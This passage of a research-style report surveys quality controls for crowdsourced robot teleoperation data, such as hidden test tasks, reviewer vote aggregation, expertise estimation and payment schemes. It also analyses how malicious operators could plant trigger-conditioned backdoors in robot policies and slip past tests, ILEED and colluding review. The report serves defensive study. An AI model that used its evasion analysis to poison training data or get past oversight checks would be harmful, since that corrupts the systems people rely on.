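A hidden test task has a known correct outcome, and the company mixes it into ordinary work without telling the worker. Crowdsourcing researchers call it a gold question. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) examined a job in which workers sorted political sentences by policy area. Each worker started with ten questions, eight of them tests, and then received pages of ten questions with one test per page. Anyone whose accuracy fell below 70% would have been rejected.

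A good test question has one undisputed answer and looks like the rest of the work, and no worker sees it twice. Experts usually have to write the answers, which is expensive, so companies keep the pool of tests small. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of tests should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. By this rule, an operator who records 1,000 demonstrations would face about 32 tests, and one who records 40, the average in RoboTurk's real-robot study, would face about six. That many tests may be enough to estimate an operator's usual accuracy, but it is a small number for finding rare, deliberate failures.

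The tests also have to continue after the first day. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) gives the example of workers who answer the first few questions accurately and the rest at random.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes that hidden tests for people who compare language models' answers use the questions whose correct answers are most certain.

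### Testing a movement that has many correct forms

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) points out that a test with a known answer makes no sense for a job such as translating a paragraph, where several answers are equally good. Steering a robot poses the same problem, because two honest operators may reach a shelf by different routes, as RoboTurk's users did. A supplier therefore can't grade a movement by comparing it with a stored correct one.

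The supplier can test operators with tasks that specify the result but not how to reach it. For example, it might ask an operator to put the red cup on the left-hand plate, and pass any demonstration in which the cup ends up there upright and the gripper never comes too close to a person. A vague task such as "tidy the table" can't serve as a test, because nobody can list the wrong results in advance. These tests would therefore miss an operator who does harm only in open-ended tasks.

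The equipment used to measure results may reveal which demonstrations are tests. If only the test plates have scales under them, operators will notice. If the supplier puts a scale under every plate, it can check every demonstration and doesn't need hidden tests. Hidden tests seem most useful for results that take a person some effort to measure, such as how firmly a plug sits in its socket.

One cost of testing is lower in robotics than in data labeling, because a demonstration of a test task can go into the training data if it passes. A company that pays someone to answer a gold question gets no new label, because it already knows the answer.

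### How much sabotage gets past the tests

Suppose an operator spoils 2% of demonstrations at random, and fails a test only when they happen to spoil it. The chance that they fail at least one of 50 tests is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{50}\approx 64\%.$$

Raising this to 95% takes 149 tests, or nearly eight hours of steering at RoboTurk's average length.

It also matters how much damage the operator does before failing a test. If a share $g$ of all tasks are tests and the operator can't tell which, each spoilt demonstration has a chance $g$ of being a test. The operator gets $h$ spoilt demonstrations into the ordinary data before failing a test with probability

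$$(1-g)^h .$$

The 2% does not appear in this formula, so an operator who spoils work less often has the same chance of doing the same damage undetected, but needs more time to do it.

| Share of tasks that are tests | Chance of placing 3 spoilt demonstrations | Chance of placing 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 60% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% |

If 5% of tasks are tests, a malicious operator gets an average of 19 spoilt demonstrations into the data before failing a test. Bühler and Schutera's attack used three, which would usually get through.

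These figures assume that honest operators never fail, but in RoboTurk's pilot nearly a third of attempts failed. Even an honest operator who fails only 5% of tests has a 92% chance of failing at least one of 50. A saboteur who has the same natural failure rate and also spoils 2% of demonstrations fails 6.9% of tests. The supplier would need about 900 tests per operator to catch such a saboteur four times out of five while wrongly flagging one honest operator in 20.

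A platform would do better to count separately the failures that honest operators hardly ever produce, such as carefully carrying the wrong object to the right place. If an honest operator does this once in 1,000 tests, the chance of seeing it in 50 tests is about 5%, so a single case justifies a closer look at the operator's other recordings.

Tests cannot catch an operator who does harm only under a condition that never occurs in them. For example, someone who takes the wrong object only when a certain box is on the table will pass any number of tests without the box. The supplier can reduce this problem by drawing test scenes from the same random mix as ordinary scenes. If the box appears in 1% of scenes, 50 tests have about a 40% chance of including it at least once.

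The operator is in a weaker position if they have to create the condition themselves, for example by using the robot to turn a cup upside down, because they must do so without knowing whether the current task is a test. As long as the test measures the harm, they run the same risk of being caught as someone who spoils demonstrations at random.

### Workers who recognise the tests

These methods work only if operators don't know which tasks are tests. Checco and colleagues studied what happens when workers share the questions they have seen. Because a company reuses a small set of test questions across many workers, the tests come up more often than ordinary questions, and together the workers can work out which questions are probably tests.

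The researchers simulated this with logs from two real jobs, assuming that every worker took part, concentrated on the questions that were probably tests and neglected the others. In the first job, with 336 workers, average accuracy on the tests stayed above the 70% limit. When tests were scarce or few people answered each ordinary question, workers could eventually finish in about a fifth of the original time. In the second job, with 230 workers, workers saved about half their time and their accuracy fell by 4%.

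Checco and colleagues expect collusion to save negligible time if only a tenth of the workers take part, because a small group sees too few of the tests. This is reassuring for a large, scattered crowd, but less so for a supplier whose 60 operators know each other, since a larger share of them could collude.

They also ran a live experiment with 244 workers, in which they controlled how accurately the tests were marked. When every test was marked correctly, workers spent longer on the tests but did not do worse on the other questions. Their overall accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, with no significant change in time per page. When a third of the tests had no mark and another third had only a weak one, the results were no different from those of workers who saw no marks. Knowing about the tests did not make these people careless, but they were ordinary workers with no reason to do damage.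 A saboteur would use the same knowledge to steer well during the tests and badly at other times.

One remedy, raising the share of tests from 4.4% to 12.4%, would have added an estimated 54% to the cost of the job. Another, always choosing the test that workers had seen least often, made no significant difference. Checco and colleagues see more promise in having software generate a different test every time and in keeping the same workers for longer, since each new recruit has to take a batch of entry tests.

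In robot teleoperation, creating a new test can be as simple as rearranging the objects on the table. A supplier would need many arrangements, because an operator who records for eight hours a day completes about 150 demonstrations of RoboTurk's average length. If 5% of them are tests, that operator takes nearly 2,000 tests a year. Even if the arrangement changes every time, operators will soon learn to be careful with a yellow mug that appears only in tests.

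### Giving the same scene to several operators

The other common check in labelling is to give each question to several workers and combine their answers, usually by majority vote. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) explains that most companies on open marketplaces rely on this because workers are anonymous and soon move on.

A supplier can't combine different routes in this way, but it can compare measurements taken from the movements, such as how hard the gripper squeezed or where it left the cup.

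Suppose ten operators each put 30 cups on the same shelf. Nine of them leave an average of 8 cm between cup and edge, and the tenth leaves an average of 5 cm. Each operator's placements have a standard deviation of about 3 cm, so a reviewer would accept a single cup 5 cm from the edge as normal. But an average over 30 cups has a standard error of only $3/\sqrt{30}\approx 0.55$ cm, so random variation would almost never put one operator's average 3 cm below the others'.

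The tenth operator may still be honest, because honest people have habits too. If the averages of honest operators vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm, about one in 40 will place cups at least 3 cm closer to the edge than the typical operator. A supplier that compares 50 operators on ten measurements each and flags the most extreme 1% of results will also get about five flags even if everybody is honest. The comparison is a good way to choose whose recordings to inspect, but it isn't strong enough evidence to dismiss anyone.

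Having several operators record the same scene reduces the variety of the data, since five recordings of one table replace recordings of five different tables. But it also prevents a saboteur from supplying all the actions for that situation. Collusion remains a problem, because if six of ten operators agree to place their cups near the edge, the four careful operators will look unusual.

### Combining reviewers' votes

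Labelling research deals with judgments like a reviewer's decision to accept or reject a demonstration. The supplier doesn't know which recordings are harmful or how good each reviewer is. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate both at once. According to Karger and colleagues, Dawid and Skene wanted to classify patients from the opinions of several clinicians.

In the version for reviewers, each demonstration is either harmful or harmless, and each reviewer has a table of error rates. For reviewer $j$, it looks like this:

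| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration is harmful | $s_j$ | $1-s_j$ |
| Demonstration is harmless | $f_j$ | $1-f_j$ |

Let $w_i$ be the estimated probability that demonstration $i$ is harmful, and let $\pi$ be the share of all demonstrations that are harmful. The calculation alternates between estimating the reviewers and estimating the demonstrations:

1. Start with a rough guess. For example, set $w_i$ to the share of reviewers who rejected demonstration $i$.
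2. Estimate each reviewer's table as if those guesses were right. Write $v_{ij}=1$ if reviewer $j$ rejected demonstration $i$ and $0$ otherwise. Then, adding over the demonstrations this reviewer saw,
$$s_j=\frac{\sum_i w_i v_{ij}}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad f_j=\frac{\sum_i (1-w_i)\,v_{ij}}{\sum_i (1-w_i)} .$$
Set $\pi$ to the average of all the $w_i$.
3. Use the new tables to update each demonstration's odds of being harmful:
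$$\frac{w_i}{1-w_i}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\;\prod_{j\text{ rejects}}\frac{s_j}{f_j}\;\prod_{j\text{ accepts}}\frac{1-s_j}{1-f_j}.$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

To see what the third step does, suppose that 1% of demonstrations are harmful, and that three reviewers each recognise half of the harmful ones and wrongly reject 2% of the harmless ones.

| Reviewers who reject, out of three | Probability that the demonstration is harmful |
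|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 99% |

A majority vote would discard demonstrations with two or three rejections. Among 1,000 demonstrations, ten of them harmful, this catches five of the harmful ones on average and wrongly discards about one harmless one. Discarding every demonstration with at least one rejection catches nearly nine of the ten but loses about 58 harmless ones. Losing 6% of the data is probably worthwhile when a few bad episodes can plant a backdoor, and another reviewer could restore many of the 58.

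The rule becomes simpler if a reviewer is right with the same probability $p$ whether or not the demonstration is harmful, and if harmful and harmless demonstrations are equally common. Each vote then has the weight

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Reviewers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 get weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. If the accurate reviewer rejects a demonstration and the other two accept it, the weighted vote rejects it by 2.20 to 0.81, while a majority vote would accept it. The probability that the demonstration is harmful is 80%. When harm is rare, the supplier must also add $\ln(\pi/(1-\pi))$ to the score for rejection, which is about $-4.60$ if 1% of demonstrations are harmful. Even if all three reviewers reject, the probability of harm is then only 17%, because the two less accurate reviewers each reject 40% of harmless demonstrations.

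Under this formula, a reviewer who consistently lies is still useful. A reviewer who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of $-2.20$, so their vote counts against an answer as strongly as the vote of a reviewer who is right 90% of the time counts for it. A reviewer is useless only if they are right half the time, which gives them a weight of zero.

A reviewer who lies only about chosen recordings is far more dangerous. Suppose the reviewer with 0.9 accuracy judges 1,000 demonstrations normally, except for three harmful ones by an accomplice, which they accept. Their measured accuracy falls to 0.897 at the lowest, and their weight to 2.16. When the other two reviewers reject those three demonstrations, the dishonest reviewer outvotes them by 2.16 to 0.81. The lie works because the reviewer's honest judgments elsewhere keep their weight high, and the votes don't show which three to distrust.

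The model also assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently, which can be false even when nobody lies. If a knife is hidden from the only camera, all the reviewers will miss it. If three reviewers each recognise half of the harmful demonstrations, all three will miss a given one 12.5% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 50% of the time when they always miss the same ones.

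Karger and colleagues warn that the result can also depend heavily on the starting guess. The calculation includes no definition of "harmful", so it might sort episodes by another difference that the reviewers agree about, such as smooth versus jerky movement. A supplier can guard against this by including test episodes it knows to be harmful and fixing $w_i=1$ for them throughout.

### What the guarantees assume about dishonest workers

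Several research groups have tried to prove how many dishonest workers such systems can tolerate. The proofs differ mainly in their assumptions about what a dishonest worker can do.

Karger and colleagues assume that worker $j$ answers every yes-or-no question correctly with the same probability $p_j$. They measure the quality of the whole crowd by the average

$$q=\mathbb{E}\big[(2p_j-1)^2\big],$$

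and show that the number of answers needed per question grows in proportion to $\frac{1}{q}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error rate. For reviewers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, $q$ is 0.24. If all of them had an accuracy of 0.9, it would be 0.64, and the supplier could manage with fewer than half as many votes.

Their method assigns questions to workers at random, then alternates between scoring the answers and scoring the workers. This is somewhat like Dawid and Skene's method, but it doesn't depend on a good starting guess. It requires the crowd to be right more often than wrong on average. Otherwise, truth-tellers would produce the same votes as liars answering questions whose correct answers were all reversed. The theory covers a worker who always lies, because $p_j=0$ contributes as much to $q$ as $p_j=1$. It doesn't cover someone who lies about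 three recordings in 1,000, because their $p_j$ changes from one recording to the next.

*The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems (2014)* found that even inaccurate information about workers' reliability can improve results a lot, but also warns that methods that infer all the answers jointly may become "extremely poor in adversarial scenarios".

Jagabathula and colleagues assume that dishonest workers may use any strategy, including one based on knowing everybody else's answers. Their method identifies workers who often disagree with the rest. When a question receives conflicting answers, the workers on each side split one penalty point. If nine reviewers accept a demonstration and one rejects it, the nine get 1/9 of a point each and the one who rejected it gets a whole point. A worker's score is their average penalty, and the company can ignore the workers with the highest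 scores. In five real labelling datasets, removing up to ten workers in this way improved accuracy by 9.8% on average.

A clever group can defeat this version. Jagabathula and colleagues give an example in which it classifies every dishonest worker as honest. They prove stronger results for a second version, in which one person on each side takes the whole point, and these people are chosen to spread the points as evenly as possible. But with any method of this kind, if the honest workers are perfectly reliable, $k$ dishonest workers can make themselves indistinguishable from $k$ honest ones, and on some questions the company can then do no better than guess.

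Penalizing reviewers of demonstrations for disagreeing with each other can favor careless reviewers over careful ones. If 1% of demonstrations are harmful, a reviewer who accepts everything without looking is right 99% of the time and rarely disagrees with anyone. A careful reviewer working with four others who each notice only one harmful demonstration in ten would be alone in about two-thirds of the correct rejections and would take the full penalty each time. A supplier should therefore check who was right in the disputed recordings before dismissing the reviewers with the highest penalties, because one of them might be its best.

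Both approaches need honest workers to prevail in some sense. In *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, Kleindessner and Awasthi allow almost half of the workers to collude perfectly and choose which questions they get wrong, so their model covers a reviewer who protects an accomplice.

Steinhardt and colleagues go further and allow the honest workers to be a minority. Their setting is similar to curating demonstrations, since workers rate items that other workers made and a manager wants to keep the good ones. The manager also has to rate a few randomly chosen items. Honest raters roughly agree, so they form one large group with similar ratings. If they make up a share $\alpha$ of the raters, there can be at most $1/\alpha$ separate groups of that size. The manager compares each group's ratings with their own and trusts the group that matches best. Without the manager's ratings, a group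 of dishonest raters who prefer different items could be indistinguishable from the honest group.

The number of ratings per person does not grow with the number of workers and items, as long as the two grow together. The price is still high. Let $\beta$ be the share of items the manager wants to keep, and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable loss in their average quality. The proof asks each worker for a number of ratings proportional to

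$$\frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^{3}\,\varepsilon^{4}},$$

and asks the manager for a number that grows roughly as $1/(\beta\varepsilon^2)$. Halving the share of honest raters therefore multiplies the number of ratings each worker must give by eight, though Steinhardt and colleagues think that workers could probably manage with fewer.

A small average loss is also the wrong target for a buyer who fears backdoors. Bühler and Schutera's three poisoned episodes made up less than 1% of their data. If a manager wants to keep 90% of the items and tolerates a loss of 1%, $1/(\beta\varepsilon^2)$ is about 11,000, even without the constants the formula omits. Their dataset had only 323 episodes, so inspecting them all would be easier.

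### Estimating skill from the demonstrations themselves

Reviewers cost money. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea behind Dawid and Skene's model to robot learning, in a method called ILEED that needs no reviewers, only the demonstrations and a record of who made each one. ILEED estimates how skilled each person is while it trains the policy, and learns more from the skilled people.

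Suppose first that the robot chooses from a fixed set of actions, $|\mathcal{A}|$ in number. ILEED gives demonstrator $i$ an expertise $\rho_i(s)$ between 0 and 1 in situation $s$. The demonstrator is assumed to take action $a$ with probability

$$\rho_i(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that training is looking for. A person with an expertise of 1 acts exactly as the ideal policy would, and one with an expertise of 0 acts at random. For a robot arm, whose movements vary continuously, low expertise means that the person's movements scatter more widely around the ideal ones.

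ILEED computes $\rho_i(s)$ from two lists of numbers, one for the skills a situation demands and one for the person's skills. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds the products and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy and both kinds of list together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every expertise value is fixed at 1, the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning.

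One experiment used data from ten artificial demonstrators, only one of which was competent, in a small simulated world with moving obstacles. Behaviour cloning scored 0.18 on average and ILEED scored 0.91. In a second experiment, each of three demonstrators had mastered a different task and acted almost at random in the other two. ILEED combined their strengths and scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator.

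The gains with human operators were smaller. Beliaev and colleagues used 300 demonstrations in which six people of varying skill steered a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Across seven selections from these data, success averaged 66.4% with ILEED and 61.6% with a strong form of behaviour cloning. Both methods scored 78.0% on the full set of 300, where ILEED should have helped most because good and bad operators were mixed. ILEED did better than behaviour cloning on several selections in which the operators had similar skill, such as the two best operators alone (72.7% against 66.0%). This suggests that some of the benefit may not come from telling good operators from bad ones. Each ILEED result is an average of only three training runs.

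ILEED's skill estimates look more convincing in a test with chess endgames. The team divided players into five groups by rating, and ILEED ranked the groups correctly without seeing the ratings. The estimates were close together, though, from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest.

### Would ILEED withstand deception?

Beliaev and colleagues tested the method on less skilled people and on artificial demonstrators with added noise, but not on anyone trying to deceive it. The formula gives some idea of what would happen if someone tried.

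If a robot has five possible actions and one operator always chooses the same wrong one while many honest operators choose the right one, ILEED can best fit the malicious operator's choices by setting their expertise to 0. This gives each action a probability of 1/5, so the operator's choices would have little influence on the learned policy. Unlike Dawid and Skene's model, ILEED can't use consistently wrong choices as evidence of the right one, because its lowest expertise value represents random choice.

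A saboteur who works well nearly all the time will get a high expertise score from ILEED. In most of their experiments, Beliaev and colleagues gave each person a single score for all situations, after finding that separate scores didn't help. Suppose everyone's score is 0.99, and in one kind of situation the saboteur supplies 10% of the recorded actions, all of them bad. The ideal policy would take the bad action there 10% of the time under plain behaviour cloning and 9.8% of the time under ILEED, so the protection is negligible.

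Separate values for different situations could help, because the nine honest operators' recordings would show that the saboteur is unreliable when the trigger is present. But this fails if only the saboteur recorded that situation, for instance because nobody else had the trigger object on the table. ILEED can then treat the saboteur as incompetent, which gives each bad action a probability of 1/5, or treat the bad action as correct and the saboteur as an expert, which gives it a probability of 1. Training favors the explanation that makes the recordings more probable, so it would teach the policy the backdoor.

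Beliaev and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes that every demonstrator sometimes encounters every situation, and they acknowledge that the method may struggle when this isn't true. They also suggest that future versions model kinds of bad demonstration besides noisy ones. *Divide and Repair* does allow for deliberately wrong demonstrations.

Collusion can also make honest operators look unskilled. If three of five operators agree on a wrong action in one situation, the most probable explanation based on that situation alone is that those three are experts there and the two honest operators are acting at random. The honest operators' good work in other situations might partly correct this error if the situations require similar skills.

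A supplier can reasonably respond to an operator's low ILEED score by offering training or reviewing some of the operator's recordings. It should still inspect recordings from operators with high scores, especially in situations that only one operator has recorded.

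## Pay, bonuses, reputation and penalties

A supplier that can tell which operators do good work can pay them more and withhold money from the others. Economists study such arrangements with the principal–agent model. The principal, here the supplier or the buyer, sets a rule that ties payment to results. The agent, here the operator, does whatever benefits them most under that rule. The principal can't see everything the agent does, so the rule can depend only on what the principal can measure.

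Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, use a version in which the worker chooses the quality $q$ that maximises

$$U(q)=w\,\Pr(\text{base}\mid q)+b\,\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q)-c(q).$$

Here $w$ is the base pay, $b$ is the bonus and $c(q)$ is the worker's cost of effort. The two probabilities reflect the worker's own guesses about how good the work has to be.

Suppose a demonstration pays $1 if accepted. An operator thinks a careless attempt has an 80% chance of acceptance and takes effort they value at 20 cents, while a careful one has a 98% chance and takes effort they value at 50 cents. After subtracting effort, the operator expects to gain 60 cents from a careless attempt and 48 cents from a careful one. The supplier then adds a 50-cent bonus, which the operator expects to win 10% of the time with careless work and 70% of the time with careful work. The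 expected gains become 65 cents for careless work and 83 cents for careful work, so the operator works carefully.

A saboteur also receives some benefit $g$ from outside, such as a competitor's money or the satisfaction of revenge. If a harmful demonstration looks as good to the supplier as a careful one, the saboteur earns the same 83 cents for it, plus $g$. Raising the bonus then increases the payoff for both equally. Pay can therefore discourage only harm that the supplier has some chance of noticing.

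### Candy, curiosity and a leaderboard

*RoboCrowd* (Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested incentives on people operating a real robot. For two weeks, visitors to a university café could control a two-armed robot by moving a second pair of arms by hand. They signed in with a university ID card and did a tutorial that took less than a minute. In total, 231 people recorded 817 episodes.

The researchers tested three incentives. The first was material, since users could keep the candy the robot fetched. The second was interest, tested by offering a hard task alongside an easy one. The third was comparison with other people, through points and a leaderboard.

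Users spent twice as long fetching Hi-Chews as fetching Tootsie Rolls, and in a separate survey of 16 people, 81% preferred Hi-Chews. This preference probably explains much of the difference, though the Hi-Chew task also used the right arm and the Tootsie Roll task the left. When the same candy was available from an open bin and a closed zip bag, users spent about four times as long on the bag. Mirchandani and colleagues take this as a sign that people enjoy a challenge, but the bag would have taken up more time even if people had chosen both tasks equally often, because opening and closing a bag takes longer than reaching into a bin.

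Volunteers spent 54.2% of the interaction time on the set tasks, 9.6% on the tutorial and 36.1% on free play, such as trying to unwrap the candy with the grippers. On the first day, when both tasks were easy, free play took up half the time. Volunteers therefore record a lot of off-task data without meaning any harm.

The researchers labelled every moment of every episode by hand on a scale from 0 to 3, so one episode could receive several labels. Free play got a 0. A 3 meant that the user completed the step smoothly with at most two retries. A 2 allowed up to four retries, or a slight error such as taking two pieces of candy. A 1 meant poor work, such as dropping candy on the table, or a method very different from the expert's, such as using the other arm. The scale helps sort beginners from skilled users, but it has no separate category for danger or intent.

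People who opened the leaderboard gave more demonstrations than people who didn't, and theirs were better on average. This is only a correlation, because users chose whether to look. Keen users may have both practised more and wanted to see their scores. To find out whether the leaderboard itself improved the work, the researchers would have had to show it to a random half of the users.

The points also depended on honesty, because users marked their own attempts as successes or failures. They received 10 points for an easy success and 20 for a hard one. In a café, lying only gets a user a higher place in the on-screen ranking, but users would have a stronger reason to lie if the points were worth money.

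### What the café data did for the robot

Mirchandani and colleagues then trained policies in three ways. The first used expert demonstrations alone, 30 to 100 per task. The second mixed the crowd's recordings with the expert ones. The third started with the mixture and finished with expert data alone, a step called fine-tuning. They tested each policy in 40 trials.

| Task | Expert data only | Mixed | Mixed, then expert only |
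|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Chew from a bin | 37.5% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Tootsie Roll from a bin | 42.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Hershey Kiss from a bin | 20% | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hi-Chew from a bin, second scene | 20% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Jelly beans from a dispenser (partial credit) | 48.9 | 8.9 | 19.7 |
| Hi-Chew from a zip bag (partial credit) | 5.4 | 17.1 | 22.1 |

The last two rows show average scores out of 100 for completing parts of the task, because no policy ever finished either one.

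Simply mixing in the crowd's data made the policy worse on four of the six tasks. Fine-tuning did better than expert data alone on four, although some of the differences are tiny. In the first row, for example, 42.5% against 37.5% is 17 successes against 15. The jelly-bean policy got much worse even with fine-tuning, and the researchers note that the crowd's recordings of that task were especially diverse. The data also helped with a new task, opening a bag of tools. A policy trained on the crowd's candy-bag recordings and then on 50 expert demonstrations slid the bag open in 80% of trials, compared with 60% for a policy trained on expert data alone.

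Some policies that had learned from the crowd picked up several pieces of candy at once, which counted as a failure because the task was to bring exactly one. Users could keep whatever the robot delivered, so they had a reason to take more than one, though some may just have been clumsy. This is an example of how a poorly chosen reward can put a consistent error into the data without anybody meaning harm.

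RoboCrowd did not test malicious contributors. The improvement from fine-tuning shows that expert data can make up for some ordinary clumsiness, but fine-tuning might not remove a backdoor, because expert recordings that never include the trigger give the policy no example of the right response to it.

### Does more money buy better work?

In 2009, Mason and Watts reported that higher pay on Mechanical Turk led workers to complete more tasks but not to do them better. They thought this was because better-paid workers also valued their work more highly, and so were no more motivated. Workers who had to fill a quota did better work for less money than workers on an equivalent piece rate.

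If operators respond in the same way, paying more per demonstration would lead each person to record more demonstrations but not better ones. A malicious operator could then supply a large share of the data while appearing to do it for the money.

Ho and colleagues found a more favourable result. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to find 20 spelling mistakes inserted into an article. They offered everyone 50 cents, and offered some workers another $1 for finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. An unconditional extra $1 had about the same effect, but brought the cost per worker to $1.50, compared with about 97 cents with the conditional bonus.

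A 5-cent bonus made little or no difference, but each extra dollar of bonus was associated with about 1.4 more mistakes found. Ho and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students did worse on IQ questions when paid very little than when paid nothing. Very small payments may likewise hurt performance in projects like RoboCrowd, whose volunteers took part for candy and fun.

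Bonuses also improved work on a second task, spotting differences between pictures, but not on copying handwriting or transcribing speech. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a task is "effort-responsive", meaning that people can do it better by trying harder. Workers who spent longer on proofreading found more mistakes, but those who spent longer on a heavily accented recording did not understand it any better.

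Teleoperation probably falls between tasks where extra effort improves the work and tasks where it doesn't. A bonus may encourage an operator to set a cup down gently, but it can't replace the month of practice a beginner needs. Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot that compares the time people spend with the quality of their work. This would need adjusting for robots, because long demonstrations are often bad ones, as in the deliberately poor recordings that Hejna and colleagues used. A supplier could instead offer the bonus on randomly chosen days and compare the same operators' results with and without it.

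In the proofreading task, workers who had to find "at least 5" mistakes to earn a bonus found 1.9 fewer than workers who had to find 25% of what others found, even though 25% of all 20 mistakes is also five. The first group may have worked less hard because they knew exactly how few mistakes they had to find. Similarly, a supplier that publishes precise limits for smoothness or speed may get demonstrations that only just meet them. But operators need to know the ordinary standards to contest an unfair rejection, even if the supplier keeps its checks for sabotage secret.

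### Double or nothing

Workers paid per answer have a reason to guess, because an answer that might be right earns more than no answer. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposes a payment rule that encourages workers to skip questions when they are unsure. The job includes test questions with known answers, which workers can't tell apart from the rest. In an example with three test questions, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with each one answered correctly, up to 80 cents. Skipping a test question leaves the reward unchanged, and answering one wrong reduces it to zero.

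Suppose a worker is certain about two of the hidden questions and 40% sure about the third. Skipping the third pays 40 cents. Answering it pays 80 cents with a probability of 0.4, or 32 cents on average, so skipping is better. At 60% confidence, answering would be better because it would pay 48 cents on average.

In general, let $T$ be the confidence above which the employer wants an answer. A correct answer multiplies the reward by $1/T$, so answering with confidence $p$ multiplies the expected reward by $p/T$, which is greater than 1 exactly when $p>T$. Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule gives workers this incentive while also paying the minimum to someone who gets every attempted hidden question wrong. Guessing at three yes-or-no questions earns an average of 10 cents under this rule, but would earn an average of 40 if each correct answer paid a third of the 80 cents.

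Shah and Zhou tried the rule in what they call preliminary experiments on nine Mechanical Turk jobs, with 35 workers for each job and payment method. Under it, workers made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, partly because they could skip the hard ones. When the researchers combined several workers' answers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice jobs, the error was still lower in most cases, often by half or more, for similar or less money.

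The rule would suit people who review demonstrations. A reviewer could accept a demonstration, reject it or answer "I'm not sure", and the supplier would base the reward on the reviewer's answers for test demonstrations known to be safe or harmful. An honest "not sure" is valuable because it sends the demonstration to another reviewer.

Applying the rule to operators takes more work, because the supplier would need hidden test tasks with measurable results, and operators would need a way to say that an attempt might have gone wrong. This could encourage honest operators to report spoiled attempts they might otherwise hide. But an honest operator who fails 5% of tests without noticing would have a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 tests and losing the whole bonus.

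Shah and Zhou assume that workers care only about their average earnings. This is reasonable for jobs that pay a few tens of cents, but much less so when a worker's rent for the week depends on the result.

The rule would do little to deter a well-paid saboteur. If 5% of tasks are hidden tests, someone who spoils three tasks has about a 14% chance of failing at least one test. With a $40 bonus at stake, the expected loss is less than $6, which anyone paying for the sabotage could easily cover.

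### Paying reviewers who agree for good reason

An employer can use hidden questions only if it knows the answers. If it doesn't, it can use peer prediction, which pays workers according to how their reports relate to other people's. Some evidence suggests this can improve ordinary work. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw compared social, financial and mixed incentives on Mechanical Turk. The two most effective schemes were punishing workers for disagreeing with others and asking them to predict other people's answers. Each raised the average score by almost half a correct answer from 2.08 in the control group, according to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011).

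Simple rewards for agreement, though, have the same weakness as the penalties that Jagabathula and colleagues tested: when harm is rare, they favour reviewers who accept everything without watching. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, correct for this by subtracting the agreement that would be expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers judge the same recording. Let $A$ be 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't, and let $x$ and $y$ be the shares of other recordings that each of them rejects. The supplier estimates $x$ and $y$ from recordings that the two reviewers don't have in common. The reward is

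$$R=A-\big[xy+(1-x)(1-y)\big].$$

If both reviewers accept everything, the reward is $1-1=0$. If each rejects 20% of recordings, the agreement expected by chance is $0.04+0.64=0.68$, so each gains 0.32 when they agree and loses 0.68 when they disagree. Two people who reject at random would earn nothing on average, so only reviewers whose judgments reflect something about the recordings make money.

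Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that no reviewer can do better by being the only one to change behaviour. No other equilibrium in their model pays more. If there is even a small chance that one of the reviewers is a trusted person, honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium. A buyer could create that chance by anonymously adding a few reviewers of its own.

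The rule works less well when harm is rare. If a share $\pi$ of demonstrations is harmful and both reviewers judge correctly with probability $p$, the average reward per recording is

$$2(2p-1)^2\,\pi(1-\pi).$$

The paper's version omits the factor of 2, which doesn't affect its conclusions. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, the average is about 0.205 if 20% of recordings are harmful, but only 0.013 if 1% are. In the 1% case, the supplier would have to pay about 16 times as much per point to reward careful work equally, or add enough test episodes to make harmful recordings more common.

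Collusion is a bigger problem. Two reviewers could agree to reject every recording with an odd number in its file name. Their verdicts would always match, the expected agreement would be 0.5, and each would earn 0.5 per recording without watching anything. That is more than twice what the careful pair earns when 20% of recordings are harmful. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that reviewers don't know who else is judging the same item. A supplier whose reviewers sit in one room can't rely on that assumption, and should at least give each reviewer different file names in a different order.

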